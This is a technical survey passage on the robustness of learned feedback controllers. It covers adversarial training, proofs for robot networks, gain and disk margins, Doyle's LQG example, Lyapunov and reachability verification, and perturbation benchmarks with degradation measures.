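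Training against an adversary can also make a controller worse than ordinary training does. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019) trained controllers to keep or change lanes in a simulated car while an adversary disturbed the steering and acceleration. They tested the controllers with slower steering and with different distances between the axles. Most of the adversarially trained controllers drove less efficiently and failed more often than the ordinary one. Ma and colleagues explain that an adversary rewarded only for causing harm nearly always applies the largest disturbance it can. The controller may then become too cautious, or adapt to the largest disturbances and handle others poorly. The one method that improved safety rewarded the adversary for using milder disturbances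 and trained the controller against an average of the adversary's past behavior.

Recent papers still describe the benefit of adversarial training in general terms. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) states that RARL produces policies that generalize better to unforeseen disturbances, and *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) states that training against disturbance forces improves generalization to changed friction or mass.

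Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, tested how far this holds. They trained controllers to balance a pendulum on a cart, with 20 random seeds per method, and removed the adversary before testing. Their method, CoDRA, scores the adversary by the cost it causes divided by the squared size of its pushes, so a harder push raises the score only if the cost grows faster than the squared size. The table shows average costs, and lower is better.

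| Training | Nominal | Constant push on the pole | Worst change of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Adversary (RARL) | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Adversary (CoDRA) | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Randomized masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |

Controllers trained with randomized masses did best when the masses changed and worst under a constant push on the pole. RARL made little difference to either result. Its slightly worse result with changed masses may be due to chance, since even CoDRA's larger gaps to the best methods were not statistically significant on this task. The constant push was more than twice as strong as any the adversaries could apply in training, so the push results don't test robustness within the range of disturbances the adversaries could produce.

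On a harder task, balancing two linked poles, CoDRA's benefit did carry over to changed masses. It performed best in eight of nine combinations of masses, although it did badly when the lower pole was light and the upper one heavy. But on average over the nine combinations, it was not clearly better than training with random pushes, so it is uncertain whether the benefit requires an adversary. These mixed results agree with Chen and colleagues' finding that the kind of change a method was designed for doesn't predict which changes it handles well.

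### A proof about the wrong requirement

The controllers in these experiments had faced only the attacks generated during training. Lechner and colleagues went further and trained networks that came with a proof that no input in a given set could cause a dangerous action, but the results on a real robot were still poor.

The robot follows a person at a distance of about a metre. It uses a laser scanner to measure the distance to surrounding objects and a network to choose among seven movements. The proofs guarantee that the robot will not choose to move forward when an object is within 20 centimetres. Lechner and colleagues tested each network in seven scenarios, such as passing through a gate or down a narrow hallway.

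| Beams showing an object within 20 cm | Range of the other beams | Accuracy on new data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | No guarantee | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams | Up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Any one beam | Up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Any one beam | Up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network completed every scenario, although an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The networks with guarantees were immune to that attack but worse at following. In the second and third rows, the failures occurred only while the robot was moving forward, in situations close to those the proof covered. Lechner and colleagues call an error transient if it occurs at an isolated input and conditional if it is confined to one region of inputs. A robot may recover from a transient error, but a conditional error lasts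 as long as the robot stays in that region.

The proofs were correct, but they concerned a different requirement from the one in the tests. The proved requirement was that the robot not drive forward into a nearby object, which a robot that stands still and never follows anyone would satisfy. The argument from worst case to ordinary case works only if the requirement is the same in both.

A second network recognized hand gestures that switch the robot's following on and off. Lechner and colleagues trained it adversarially but didn't prove that it was robust to attacks. When trained against attacks of up to one brightness step per pixel, the network misread two gestures over the seven scenarios, the same number as without adversarial training. When trained against attacks of up to two steps, which people can't see, it misread 18. The tests covered only one robot and used small datasets, and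 better training methods might reduce the loss of accuracy.

### Adversarial tests as evidence about ordinary use

Attacks are useful for finding weak spots. The attack on the ordinary following network revealed a dangerous failure that seven successful runs had not. Engineers can then check whether real objects ever produce similar scans, for instance by placing boxes, chair legs and people close to the robot. If they do, the attack has found a fault that can occur in ordinary use. Researchers also use adversarial searches to help estimate how often failures occur, but a successful attack alone doesn't provide that estimate.

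A network can fail an adversarial test even though random noise rarely causes it to make errors. Suppose noise with σ = 0.1 causes a network to misread an image once in a billion times. By the formula for a flat boundary, the nearest error is 0.6 away, while the noise has a typical length of 39. An attacker who can change the image by 1 will therefore succeed every time. At ten images per second with independent noise, the same network would make an error about once in three years. The attack would be a reason to reject the network if attackers are a concern or if one misread image could be fatal, but it does not show that the network is generally sensitive to noise.

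A worst-case result can also bound ordinary performance if there is a physical reason to believe that the disturbances it covers include those that will occur. For example, if measurements show that the wind on a certain road never pushes a car more than 1 centimetre per step, the 2-centimetre limit for k = 0.5 holds in ordinary use, although it may be pessimistic. If the gusts are independent and equally likely to take any value within the 1-centimetre limit, the car's position has a standard deviation of only 0.67 centimetres. An attack that moved the car by 1.5 centimetres would not establish the bound, because a better attack might move it further. The calculation also assumes fresh measurements and a motor that works as modelled, so it must be redone for a car with a slow camera.

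## Stability margins and proofs under bounded model error

A stability margin measures how far a feedback loop can depart from its model before it becomes unstable. Related methods prove that a loop stays stable or safe for every plant or disturbance in a stated set.

### Gain, phase and delay margins

Suppose someone cuts a feedback loop at the motor and feeds in a steady sine wave. The wave passes through the plant, the sensors and the controller, and comes back with a different size and some lag. Since a controller pushes against errors, a wave that comes back without lag opposes the original, but one that lags by half a cycle, or 180 degrees, reinforces it. If the lagging wave also comes back at its original size, it will sustain itself once the loop is closed, and the loop is on the edge of instability.

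Three margins measure the distance from this edge, and each of them changes only one thing:

- The gain margin is the range of factors by which the loop's amplification can change before the loop becomes unstable.
- The phase margin is the extra lag, in degrees, that the loop can take.
- The delay margin is the extra delay, in seconds or time steps, that the loop can take.

A delay of T seconds makes a wave of frequency ω lag by a further ω·T radians. What counts is the lag at the crossover frequency, where the wave comes back at exactly its original size, so

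delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

A loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees (0.785 radians) and a crossover frequency of 10 radians per second tolerates about 0.079 seconds of extra delay. At 40 radians per second, the same phase margin allows only 0.020 seconds, so a faster controller is more sensitive to delay from a slow camera or computer.

For the car in the lane example, the margins are as follows.

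| Strength k | Largest gain factor | Phase margin | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 76° | 2.6 steps |
| 1 | 2 | 60° | 1 step |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 41° | 0.4 steps |

The delay margins explain why the car settled only with k = 0.5 when measurements were one step old. The car's gain has no lower limit except zero, because the car stays where it is without control. A plant that falls over by itself, such as an upright pole, needs a minimum amount of correction, so its gain margin also has a lower limit.

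### The disk margin

Real plants seldom change in gain alone or phase alone. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) compares a simple model of a hard disk drive with measurements from many drives, which differ from the model in both gain and phase at high frequencies. The classical margins measure each change separately, but a combination can be far more dangerous than either change alone. In one of the paper's examples, the loop stays stable until the gain alone rises by a factor of 3.6 or the phase alone lags by an extra 29 degrees. But a 23% increase in gain together with an extra lag of 23 degrees makes it unstable.

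The disk margin covers both changes at once. Let L(jω) be the loop response, a complex number whose length and angle give the change in a wave's size and phase on one trip around the loop. With the usual sign convention, the edge of instability is L = −1. Multiply L by a complex factor f, where f = 1 is the nominal loop, the length of f changes the gain and its angle changes the phase. The allowed factors are

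f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)·δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)·δ), with |δ| < α

where δ is any complex number shorter than α. For moderate α, these factors fill a disk that contains 1. The skew σ determines whether the disk allows more room for increases or decreases in gain, and σ = 0 treats them equally. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable for every f in the disk:

α_max = 1 / (maximum over ω of |S(jω) + ½(σ − 1)|), where S = 1/(1 + L)

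If L is close to −1 at some frequency, S is very large there and the margin is small. In the example above, the disk margin for σ = 0 is 0.46. This guarantees stability if the gain alone changes by a factor between 0.63 and 1.59, if the phase alone changes by up to 25.8 degrees, or if both change by any combination in the disk.

A loop can have good classical margins and a poor disk margin. Seiler and colleagues give an extreme case with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a gain that can vary by factors between 0.2 and 2.1. The loop's response still passes close to −1, at a point that neither a gain change alone nor a phase change alone would reach. Seiler and colleagues explain that controllers designed by hand had too few adjustable parameters for this to happen. Automated design over a rich class of controllers, such as neural networks, can improve both classical margins while making the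 loop more sensitive to combined changes in gain and phase.

The same problem arises with several actuators. A test that weakens a car's steering and brakes separately can miss an instability that occurs only when both are slightly weak. The disk margin extends to simultaneous changes in several channels.

### Doyle's example

A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) is the best controller for a linear plant when the controller observes the full state and the cost is a weighted sum of the squared state and the squared action. In continuous time, an LQR with a single actuator always has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees, and its gain can fall by up to half or rise without limit without making the system unstable.

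With partial observations and Gaussian noise, the best controller combines the LQR with a Kalman filter, which uses a model of the plant to estimate the state from past measurements and actions. This combination is called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. In 1978 John Doyle published an example proving that LQG controllers have no guaranteed margins. In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) converted the example to time steps of 0.1 seconds and examined whether a learned policy has the same weakness.

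The plant has two states, both of which grow without control:

x₁(t+1) = 1.1052·x₁(t) + 0.1105·x₂(t) + 0.0053·u(t) + 0.1105·w(t)

x₂(t+1) = 1.1052·x₂(t) + 0.1052·u(t) + 0.1052·w(t)

y(t) = x₁(t) + v(t)

The cost per step was 1,000·(x₁ + x₂)² + u², the disturbance w had a variance of 1,000, and the sensor noise v had a variance of 1. The policy had two internal states and four adjustable parameters. The search took 100 steps of gradient ascent from each of 30,000 random settings. Venkataraman and Seiler calculated the expected reward exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, so a lack of data cannot explain the result.

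| | Optimal controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Gain factors tolerated | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070° | 0.331° |

The learned policy's cost was within 8.3% of the optimum, but a motor only 1.1% stronger than the simulated one would make the loop unstable. A better search would not have helped, because the optimal controller is even more fragile and fails if the gain rises by 0.07%.

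This did not show up in the reward because training used a single plant, with the gain exactly at its nominal value. At that gain the loop is stable and the average cost is finite, but the cost becomes infinite once the gain factor exceeds 1.0109.

In Doyle's example, the loop can be close to instability with barely any increase in the cost. Such a loop has some motion that dies out very slowly, which would normally raise the cost. Here the cost penalizes only the sum of the two states, so the optimal controller can let them return slowly from positions where they cancel out. The Kalman filter has a matching weakness. The disturbance pushes both states by almost the same amount, so it rarely causes errors in the estimated difference between them, and the filter corrects such errors slowly. A motor with the wrong gain does cause these errors, because it acts almost entirely on the second state.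 The controller then acts on a wrong estimate, and its action makes the estimate worse.

Adding more noise in training does not reveal the weakness either. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that the optimal controller's margins shrink as the disturbance grows. An external disturbance has the same size whatever the controller does, but an error in the motor's gain is proportional to the controller's action and can therefore build up around the loop.

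### Random variation in the motor

Venkataraman and Seiler's remedy is to vary the motor during training. They multiplied each action by 1 + δ, with δ drawn uniformly between −b and b, and ran 20 searches at each of five levels of b from 0 to 0.4. As b increased, the disk margin increased and performance on the nominal plant worsened. Designers can therefore use b to trade performance for robustness, but they have to measure the resulting margin because the training range does not directly give it.

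Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, give a simple case in which the gain in robustness is easy to calculate. Suppose the closed loop is x(t+1) = (a + δ(t))·x(t), where δ(t) is a fresh random number at every step with mean 0 and variance α. The average of x² dies out only if a² + α is below 1. Any controller that passes this test also keeps the loop stable under every constant error φ with

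|φ| ≤ √(a² + α) − |a|

If the random variation has variance α = 0.19, a controller that passes the test must have |a| below 0.9, so it tolerates any constant error of up to 0.1. Without random variation, α is 0 and the bound guarantees no such tolerance. The random variation must have a standard deviation of 0.44, more than four times the constant error that the test guarantees, because fresh random errors partly cancel and a constant error does not.

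### Whether sensible settings solve the problem

Engineers use LQG controllers widely, which suggests that Doyle's example may depend on odd settings. Its cost function has large weights, and a single disturbance pushes both states equally, which is unusual.

Milder weights do not help. In the original continuous-time version, let q be the weight on the states and p the strength of the disturbance, relative to a control weight and sensor noise of 1. The loop becomes unstable when the gain factor reaches

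1 + 1 / [(2 + √(4 + q))·(2 + √(4 + p))]

This is below 1.0625 however small q and p are, so a 6.25% increase is enough to destabilize the loop at any setting.

Changing where the modeled disturbance enters does help. If the designer models the disturbance in the Kalman filter as acting only on the second state, as the motor does, then with q = 1 and p = 1 the loop tolerates gain factors between 0.91 and 1.08, which is still poor. With p = 1,000,000, it tolerates factors between 0.52 and 6. Assuming a strong disturbance at the motor keeps the filter from relying on its prediction of what the motor does.

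The objection is therefore partly right, because a designer who calculates the margins can repair this controller by entering false noise figures. But the designer has to know that something is wrong and change the right figures, since entering stronger noise on both states reduces the margins. If a learning algorithm samples the true disturbances and maximizes reward, nothing in its training favors this repair.

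The same problem appeared when Venkataraman and Seiler tried a simplified model of a flexible aircraft, which moves as a rigid body at low frequencies and vibrates at higher ones. The optimal LQG controller had a cost of 0.0072 and tolerated a gain change of less than 1% in the symmetric disk test. In 25 searches without random variation, the learned policies had costs between 0.0075 and 0.0085. The least robust policy was guaranteed to tolerate a gain increase of only 1.3%, and the most robust an increase of 31%. Policies with nearly equal costs can therefore differ greatly in robustness.

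In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) call their version of Doyle's plant "contrived" and offer no direct physical application for it, but they note that similar sensitivity occurs more generally in plants that respond strongly in some directions and weakly in others. They also found a fragile variant that is stable without control. They point out that the LQR's guaranteed margins hold only in continuous time. In discrete time, where digital controllers work, even a controller that observes the full state can have an arbitrarily small gain margin.

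### How much data a fragile plant needs

Lee and colleagues also asked how much data a learner needs to control such plants well. In their setting, an exploration policy records N independent runs of a plant with unknown parameters. An algorithm turns the recordings into a fixed linear controller. Its excess cost is the amount by which its long-run cost exceeds that of the best controller for the true plant. They proved that, once N is large enough,

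expected excess cost ≥ Tr(H·FI⁻¹) / (4N)

for the worst plant in a small neighbourhood of the given one. H is the Hessian, a matrix that measures how steeply the cost rises when someone designs the controller for slightly wrong parameters. FI is the Fisher information, which measures how much one run reveals about the parameters. With a single unknown parameter, the right-hand side is H/(4·FI·N). A plant is therefore hard to learn if small errors in the parameters are expensive, if the recordings say little about those parameters, or both.

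The bound applies to every algorithm of this kind, including those that give the controller a longer history of observations. It is also nearly the best possible, because when N is large, the ordinary method of estimating the parameters by maximum likelihood and then designing the controller as if the estimates were exact has an excess cost of only twice the bound.

In their version of Doyle's plant, the unknown parameter is the strength of the motor, and the weight on the action and the variance of the sensor noise both equal r. As r approaches zero, H grows like 2,048/r^1.5, while the information in the recordings and the optimal cost approach constants. Dividing r by 100 therefore requires 1,000 times as much data for the same excess cost. A better sensor makes learning harder here because, with little noise and a small weight on the action, the optimal controller becomes very aggressive,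 and small errors in its model then increase the cost more. In the variant that is stable without control, H grows at the same rate but is about 800 times smaller.

The sensors can also make a plant hard to learn. In another of their examples, a design parameter s determines how the sensor combines two states. As s grows, the cost of errors rises in proportion to s and the information falls in proportion to 1/s², so the data needed grows like s³. The optimal cost settles at a constant, so an engineer who considered only how well the plant could be controlled would see no reason to avoid a large s.

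In *How are policy gradient methods affected by the limits of control?*, Ziemann, Tsiamis and colleagues (2022) found that a related problem arises during training. Policy gradient methods improve a controller by estimating from data how the cost changes with the controller's parameters. For an unstable plant whose actuator has very little effect, these estimates become arbitrarily noisy, whatever method produces them.

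More data reduces the excess cost but does not create a stability margin. With unlimited data, the learner in Lee and colleagues' setting learns the optimal controller for the plant it recorded, and in Doyle's example that controller fails if the motor later becomes 0.07% stronger. The bound also assumes that the learner's model can represent the true plant. Lee and colleagues consider a learner that fixes one entry of its motor model at a value that is off by ε. The excess cost is then proportional to ε²·H, and no amount of data removes it.

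### Neural controllers with guaranteed margins

A linear controller doubles its action when the observation doubles, so it has one gain at each frequency. A neural network may respond strongly to small errors and weakly to large ones, so a margin calculated near one operating point is little guide to its behavior elsewhere. A guarantee requires a condition that covers all the ways the network can respond.

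Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, guarantee a stability margin by replacing each unit of the network, whose output lies between zero and its input, with the set of all functions that have this property. They also extend the disk margin to changes in the loop that are nonlinear or vary over time. If the loop is stable for every combination of such functions and changes, it is stable for the actual network under all of those changes. A computer can check this condition as a set of matrix inequalities. Training alternates between a step that raises the reward and a step that checks the condition and, if the check fails, moves the network to a nearby one that passes.

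The method was tested in simulation on a flexible rod mounted on a cart, with a required disk margin of 0.353. This margin allows the gain to vary by a factor between 0.70 and 1.43, or the phase by 20 degrees. The maximum possible reward was 4,000.

| Controller | Guaranteed margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, unconstrained | None | About 3,000 |
| Neural network with margin | 0.353 | About 2,250 |
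| Linear controller with margin | 0.353 | About 1,500 |

The network got a quarter less reward with the guarantee than without it, but it still did much better than a linear controller with the same guarantee. These figures are averages over three training runs of small networks, and the one with the guarantee had only 16 nonlinear units.

Junnarkar and colleagues proved the margin for a rigid rod with two states but simulated a flexible rod with four. The proof applies to the flexible rod only if the effect of its bending lies within the disk. The rigid model also has no limit on the force, whereas the simulation capped it at 20 newtons. If the controller commands 40 newtons, only half of that is applied, and this 50% loss exceeds the 30% the margin covers.

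### Lyapunov certificates

A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every path the closed loop can take. In the example of the car in the lane, V = x² is such a function. With k = 0.5 and a motor of strength g, each step multiplies V by (1 − 0.5g)², which is below 1 for every g between 0 and 4. This proves stability for all those motors at once and gives the same gain margin as before.

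For a nonlinear plant, V often falls only in part of the state space. If it falls everywhere inside the region where V is below some level c, a path that starts there stays there and converges to the target. The proof then covers only the states in that region.

In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) train one network as the controller and another as V. They then try to prove that V falls at every point of the region, which random samples cannot establish. Their program calculates bounds on how V changes over whole boxes of states and splits a box when its bounds are too loose. The time this takes rises steeply with the number of state variables.

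| Plant | States | Evidence for stability | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and other small plants | 2 | Proof over the region | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Cart and pole | 4 | Proof over the region | 21 hours |
| Quadrotor drone moving in a plane | 6 | Proof only that paths stay in a smaller region; a search found no counterexamples to stability | 58 hours |
| Quadrotor drone in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million sampled paths, all of which converged | No proof |

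For the largest plant, longer searches often still found points where V did not fall. For the cart and pole, the region covers less than 1% of the box of states used in training. The proofs also leave out a small area around the target, where the learned V need not fall, so they show that the pole gets close to upright and stays close, but not that it settles exactly upright.

Other recent results cover systems of similar size. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) obtained a proof for a learned controller that keeps a simulated iron ball floating in a magnetic field, a plant with three states. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) uses networks whose structure guarantees that V is positive, so there is less to prove, but it leaves plants with more states to future work. By comparison, the network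 that turned the InnoCube satellite takes 39 numbers as input, and a driving network that works from camera images takes far more.

The proofs by Li and colleagues assume that no disturbance acts on the plant. Input-to-state stability is a stronger property that allows for disturbances. It requires the error to stay below the sum of two terms, one that depends on the starting error and dies out, and one that depends on the largest disturbance. For the car with k = 0.5,

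|x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t·|x(0)| + 2·(largest |w|)

For a wind of 1 centimetre per step, the second term equals the 2-centimetre limit on the car's drift. The bound holds for any starting point and any wind because the car's equations are linear. A nonlinear plant may have such a bound only for small disturbances, because a strong gust can push it out of the region where V decreases.

A stability proof may also use an approximation of the plant's equations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a test problem that replaces the equations of a planar quadrotor with a small neural network trained to imitate them, which makes the problem easier for verification programs. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilizes this network. Extending the result to the quadrotor's equations would require a bound on the difference between the network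 and the equations, and a proof that the controller tolerates a difference of that size.

### Reachable sets

A different kind of proof covers all possible paths for a limited time. The program starts with a set of initial states and computes a set containing every state the plant could reach after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the plant is safe for that many steps. Suppose the car with k = 0.5 starts at most 10 centimetres from the centre, and wind pushes it at most 1 centimetre per step. After one step it is within 6 centimetres of the centre, after two within 4, and after three within 3.

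Exact sets are usually too complicated to store, so programs use larger sets with simpler shapes. These can grow quickly if the program ignores how quantities depend on each other. The car's position lies between −10 and 10, and its correction between −5 and 5. A program that treats the two as independent must include the case where a car at 10 is corrected by 5 in the wrong direction, so it reports a range of −15 to 15 even without wind. This range is still a valid bound, but it is too wide to prove that the car stays in its lane, even if the car does.

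Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, present CLIPPER, a program that tracks these dependencies across time steps and splits the problem into smaller parts where the bounds are loose. They tested it on 12 problems from a 2025 competition, with 2 to 12 states and 10 to 50 time steps. The controller meets its requirement in eight of the problems. CLIPPER proved this for six of the eight, taking from half a second to 14 minutes, and the largest of the six had six states. The best rival program, CORA, proved five. None of the programs handled the quadrotor with 12 states or a docking spacecraft with only four, so the number of states alone does not determine how hard a proof is.

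In the other four problems, the requirement does not hold, and ordinary sampling produced paths that violated it. For a controller that often fails, a few simulated runs take less work than attempting a proof.

These proofs hold for the stated starting states and number of steps, and for disturbances in a set that the engineer supplies. Akinwande and colleagues also approximated each plant's continuous motion with a series of straight-line steps, so their proofs apply to that approximation. An engineer can account for a weak motor by enlarging the set of disturbances to contain the missing force, but the reachable sets then grow and a proof becomes harder to find. A proof does not cover an error that nobody included, even one that seems small. For example, a correct proof that the car with k = 1.5 stays in its lane when its measurements are fresh does not cover the one-step delay that makes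 it leave the road.

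## Perturbation tests and how performance degrades

Networks that steer from camera images are too large for the available proof methods, so most evidence about their robustness comes from perturbation tests. In these tests, engineers change something in a simulated control loop and measure how much worse the controller performs. The tests work for any controller, but their results cover only the changes the engineers tried.

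### The standard test

Chen and colleagues use a procedure that is typical of recent benchmarks:

1. Train the controller and freeze its parameters.
2. Choose where a change enters the loop and what it affects. For example, it may enter through the plant's dynamics and affect gravity.
3. Choose several severities. On three simulated legged robots, Chen and colleagues change gravity by 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in both directions.
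4. Choose a resampling rule, which determines whether a random value changes at every step, changes once per episode or stays fixed.
5. Run the same episodes for every controller at every severity, with the same random starting states.
6. Repeat the test with controllers trained from different random seeds.
7. Plot the average score against severity. The result is a degradation curve.

Running the same episodes for every controller removes much of the luck from a comparison. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares robot policies on 1,506 perturbed tasks, with one attempt per task. In one comparison with a moved camera, 71 tasks succeeded only under the new policy and 9 only under the baseline. If the policies were equally good, each of these 80 tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and 71 would be about seven standard deviations above the expected 40. In another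 comparison the split was 31 to 28, which could easily be chance.

Running more episodes gives a better estimate of how one trained policy performs, while training with more seeds shows whether the training method reliably produces good policies. Chen and colleagues mostly used 5 seeds and ran 20 episodes per seed in each condition, which gives 100 episodes but only five policies. A buyer evaluating one particular controller would learn more from 100 episodes with that controller.

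Even a perfect result in a few episodes is weak evidence. Wei, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *ControlHarbor*, a benchmark for controllers that AI agents write, use a standard formula for this. If a controller passes all of n independent runs, its failure probability is, with 95% confidence, at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 45% for 5 runs, 14% for 20 and 7% for 40.

### Measures of degradation

Suppose that a test gives the following average scores for two controllers, C and D.

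| Severity | 0 (nominal) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 96 | 90 | 78 | 60 |
| D | 70 | 69 | 68 | 66 | 63 |

Suppose also that at level 4, C exceeds a safety limit in 1% of episodes and D in 8%. Which controller ranks higher then depends on which of the common measures is used.

| Measure | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Retention (score at level 4 divided by nominal score) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
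| Score at level 4 | 60 | 63 |
| Area under the curve, divided by the range of severities | 86 | 67 |
| First level at which a required score of 75 fails | 4 | 0 |
| First level at which a required score of 62 fails | 4 | None |
| Rate of constraint violation at level 4 | 1% | 8% |

Retention makes D look far more robust, although the two nearly tie at full severity and C does better at every milder level. Retention also depends on where the scale starts. Adding a bonus of 100 points to every score would raise C's retention from 0.60 to 0.80 without changing its behavior. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling each raw score R:

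score = 100·(R − R_min)/(R_max − R_min)

R_min is usually the score of a policy that acts at random, and R_max is the score of an expert or another strong reference. A retention of 0.5 then means the controller has lost half its advantage over random actions.

Dividing the area under the curve by the range of severities gives the average score if all severities in that range are equally likely. Real conditions are often mild most of the time, and a tester who knows how often each severity occurs can weight it accordingly. *MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the area to score controllers for a simulated human body with 416 muscles, varying the noise in actions and observations and the strength of the muscles. Each figure in the table is an average over 22 tasks, such as walking, squatting and climbing stairs.

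| Training method | Success rate | Area under the success curve (maximum 100) | Tasks with any success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynSyn-SAC | 52.0% | 41.6 | 16 |
| DepRL | 48.4% | 43.7 | 22 |
| PPO | 3.4% | 3.1 | 1 |

DynSyn-SAC has the higher success rate and DepRL the larger area. Dividing the area by the success rate gives a rough measure of how much performance each controller retains under perturbation. PPO scores highest on this measure, at 0.93, compared with 0.90 for DepRL and 0.80 for DynSyn-SAC, but PPO almost always fails, so it has little success for perturbations to reduce.

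The severity at which a requirement first fails avoids this defect, because a controller that never meets the requirement fails at level 0. It is also easy to use if the tester reports it in physical units. For example, a company that knows its camera has a delay of 30 milliseconds can tell whether a controller that works up to a delay of 40 milliseconds is good enough. The tester learns only that the failure begins between two tested levels, but can narrow the interval by testing a level halfway between them.

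### Standard and robust training methods

Chen and colleagues built on earlier benchmarks. The Real-World RL suite (2020) tests delays and combinations of disturbances. Robust-Gymnasium (2025) covers errors in observations, actions, dynamics and rewards, as well as changed scenes. Chen and colleagues' library contains 23 algorithms, of which 6 are standard, 15 are robust and 2 combine robustness with safety limits. Its tests use 273 perturbation configurations, each a particular change at a particular strength.

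The main comparison covers 20 of the algorithms and 220 of the configurations. Both groups' scores fell as the changes became more severe, and the robust methods lost about half their advantage. On the legged robots, the mildest level changes gravity, body shape or motor strength by 10%. One of the robust methods, DR-SAC, randomized the same quantities by up to 10% during training, so only the three harsher levels test it outside its training range.

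Part of the robust methods' advantage comes from the standard algorithms they modify. The next table compares groups of these methods with their own base algorithms and with the average of all six standard algorithms.

| How the methods seek robustness | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over average standard algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Change the learning rule, using a simulator | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Disturb the simulator during training | 6.6 | 9.6 |
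| Change the learning rule, using fixed data | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Alter or extend the fixed data | −0.1 | 7.6 |
| Generate possible futures from fixed data | 2.5 | 9.8 |

The methods in the last row have the largest advantage over the average standard algorithm, but most of it disappears when they are compared with their own base algorithm, and the 95% interval for the remaining 2.5 points includes zero. The first row may also overstate the benefit of robust training, because two of its three methods were trained for about 5 million steps and their base algorithm for only 2 million. Chen and colleagues kept this difference in training length because the inventors of those two methods had used it in their comparison.

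Another 44 configurations, almost all on the one-legged robot Hopper, test one source of change at a time. The results show that the kind of change a method is designed for doesn't reliably predict its strengths. Among the methods that train in a simulator, DR-SAC, designed for changed dynamics, also did best under delayed actions, and ATLA-SA-PPO, designed for errors in observations, also did best under errors in actions. Other methods designed for the same changes did worse. ATLA-SA-PPO has a memory of the last 100 steps, which may help it with lasting errors.

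When control delay, pushes, noise and changes in friction, mass and motor strength were combined, the best method trained in a simulator and the best one trained on fixed data both fell below half their nominal scores. This happened on both Hopper and a task in which an arm pushes an object to a goal, and in both the combination was worse than any single change. On Hopper, a delay of one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds) cut the score by about two-thirds on its own, because a late correction makes the robot fall instead of just slowing it down.

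### Controllers designed for speed

Wei and colleagues tested what happens when the designer's instructions do not mention robustness. They gave AI coding agents an hour to write a controller as a short program without neural networks. Some tasks required only that a simulated robot move fast and earn at least 90% of the reward of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They then ran the successful programs 16 times under each of several changes. The table shows how often the robot stayed upright and moved forward.

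| Program | Reward | Nominal | Torso 20% heavier | Friction 30% lower | Motors 20% weaker | Gravity 10% stronger | Push of 75 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, for speed | 5,265 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Two-legged walker, earlier reference program | 3,254 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Humanoid, for speed | 6,315 | 94% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
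| Humanoid, for speed and robustness | 5,624 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The program in the first row is a linear rule. It has no neural network, but it is still a learned controller because an automatic search found its settings in simulation. Both humanoid programs use SIMBICON, an established method for two-legged walking. The robust version's reward was only 11% lower than the fast one's, so in this case the fragility came from what the task required rather than from the method.

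Policies trained by reinforcement learning had similar weaknesses. The reference policy for Hopper fell in every run under two of four changes. Training with randomized physics did not help on Hopper, but it produced walker and humanoid policies that passed the robustness test at walking pace. A humanoid policy that had also trained with noise and delay withstood 100-newton pushes in 95% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the best program. Each of these policies comes from a single training run, and each agent had about three attempts per task, so the results do not show how often either approach works.

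### Steady tracking and restless actuators

A controller can keep its score under perturbation by working its actuators much harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) compared four learned controllers with LQI, a classical linear-quadratic regulator that also reacts to accumulated past errors. All five used the same cost function. One task was to turn a simulated underwater vehicle to a new heading. The table gives the squared tracking error and the total movement of the rudder command for this task, first in ideal conditions and then with a disturbance and sensor noise.

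| Controller | Tracking error, ideal | Tracking error, perturbed | Rudder movement, ideal | Rudder movement, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQI (classical) | 15.2 | 15.8 | 10.0 | 12.4 |
| DDPG | 2.1 | 2.3 | 43.9 | 141.2 |
| TD3 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 65.5 | 143.8 |
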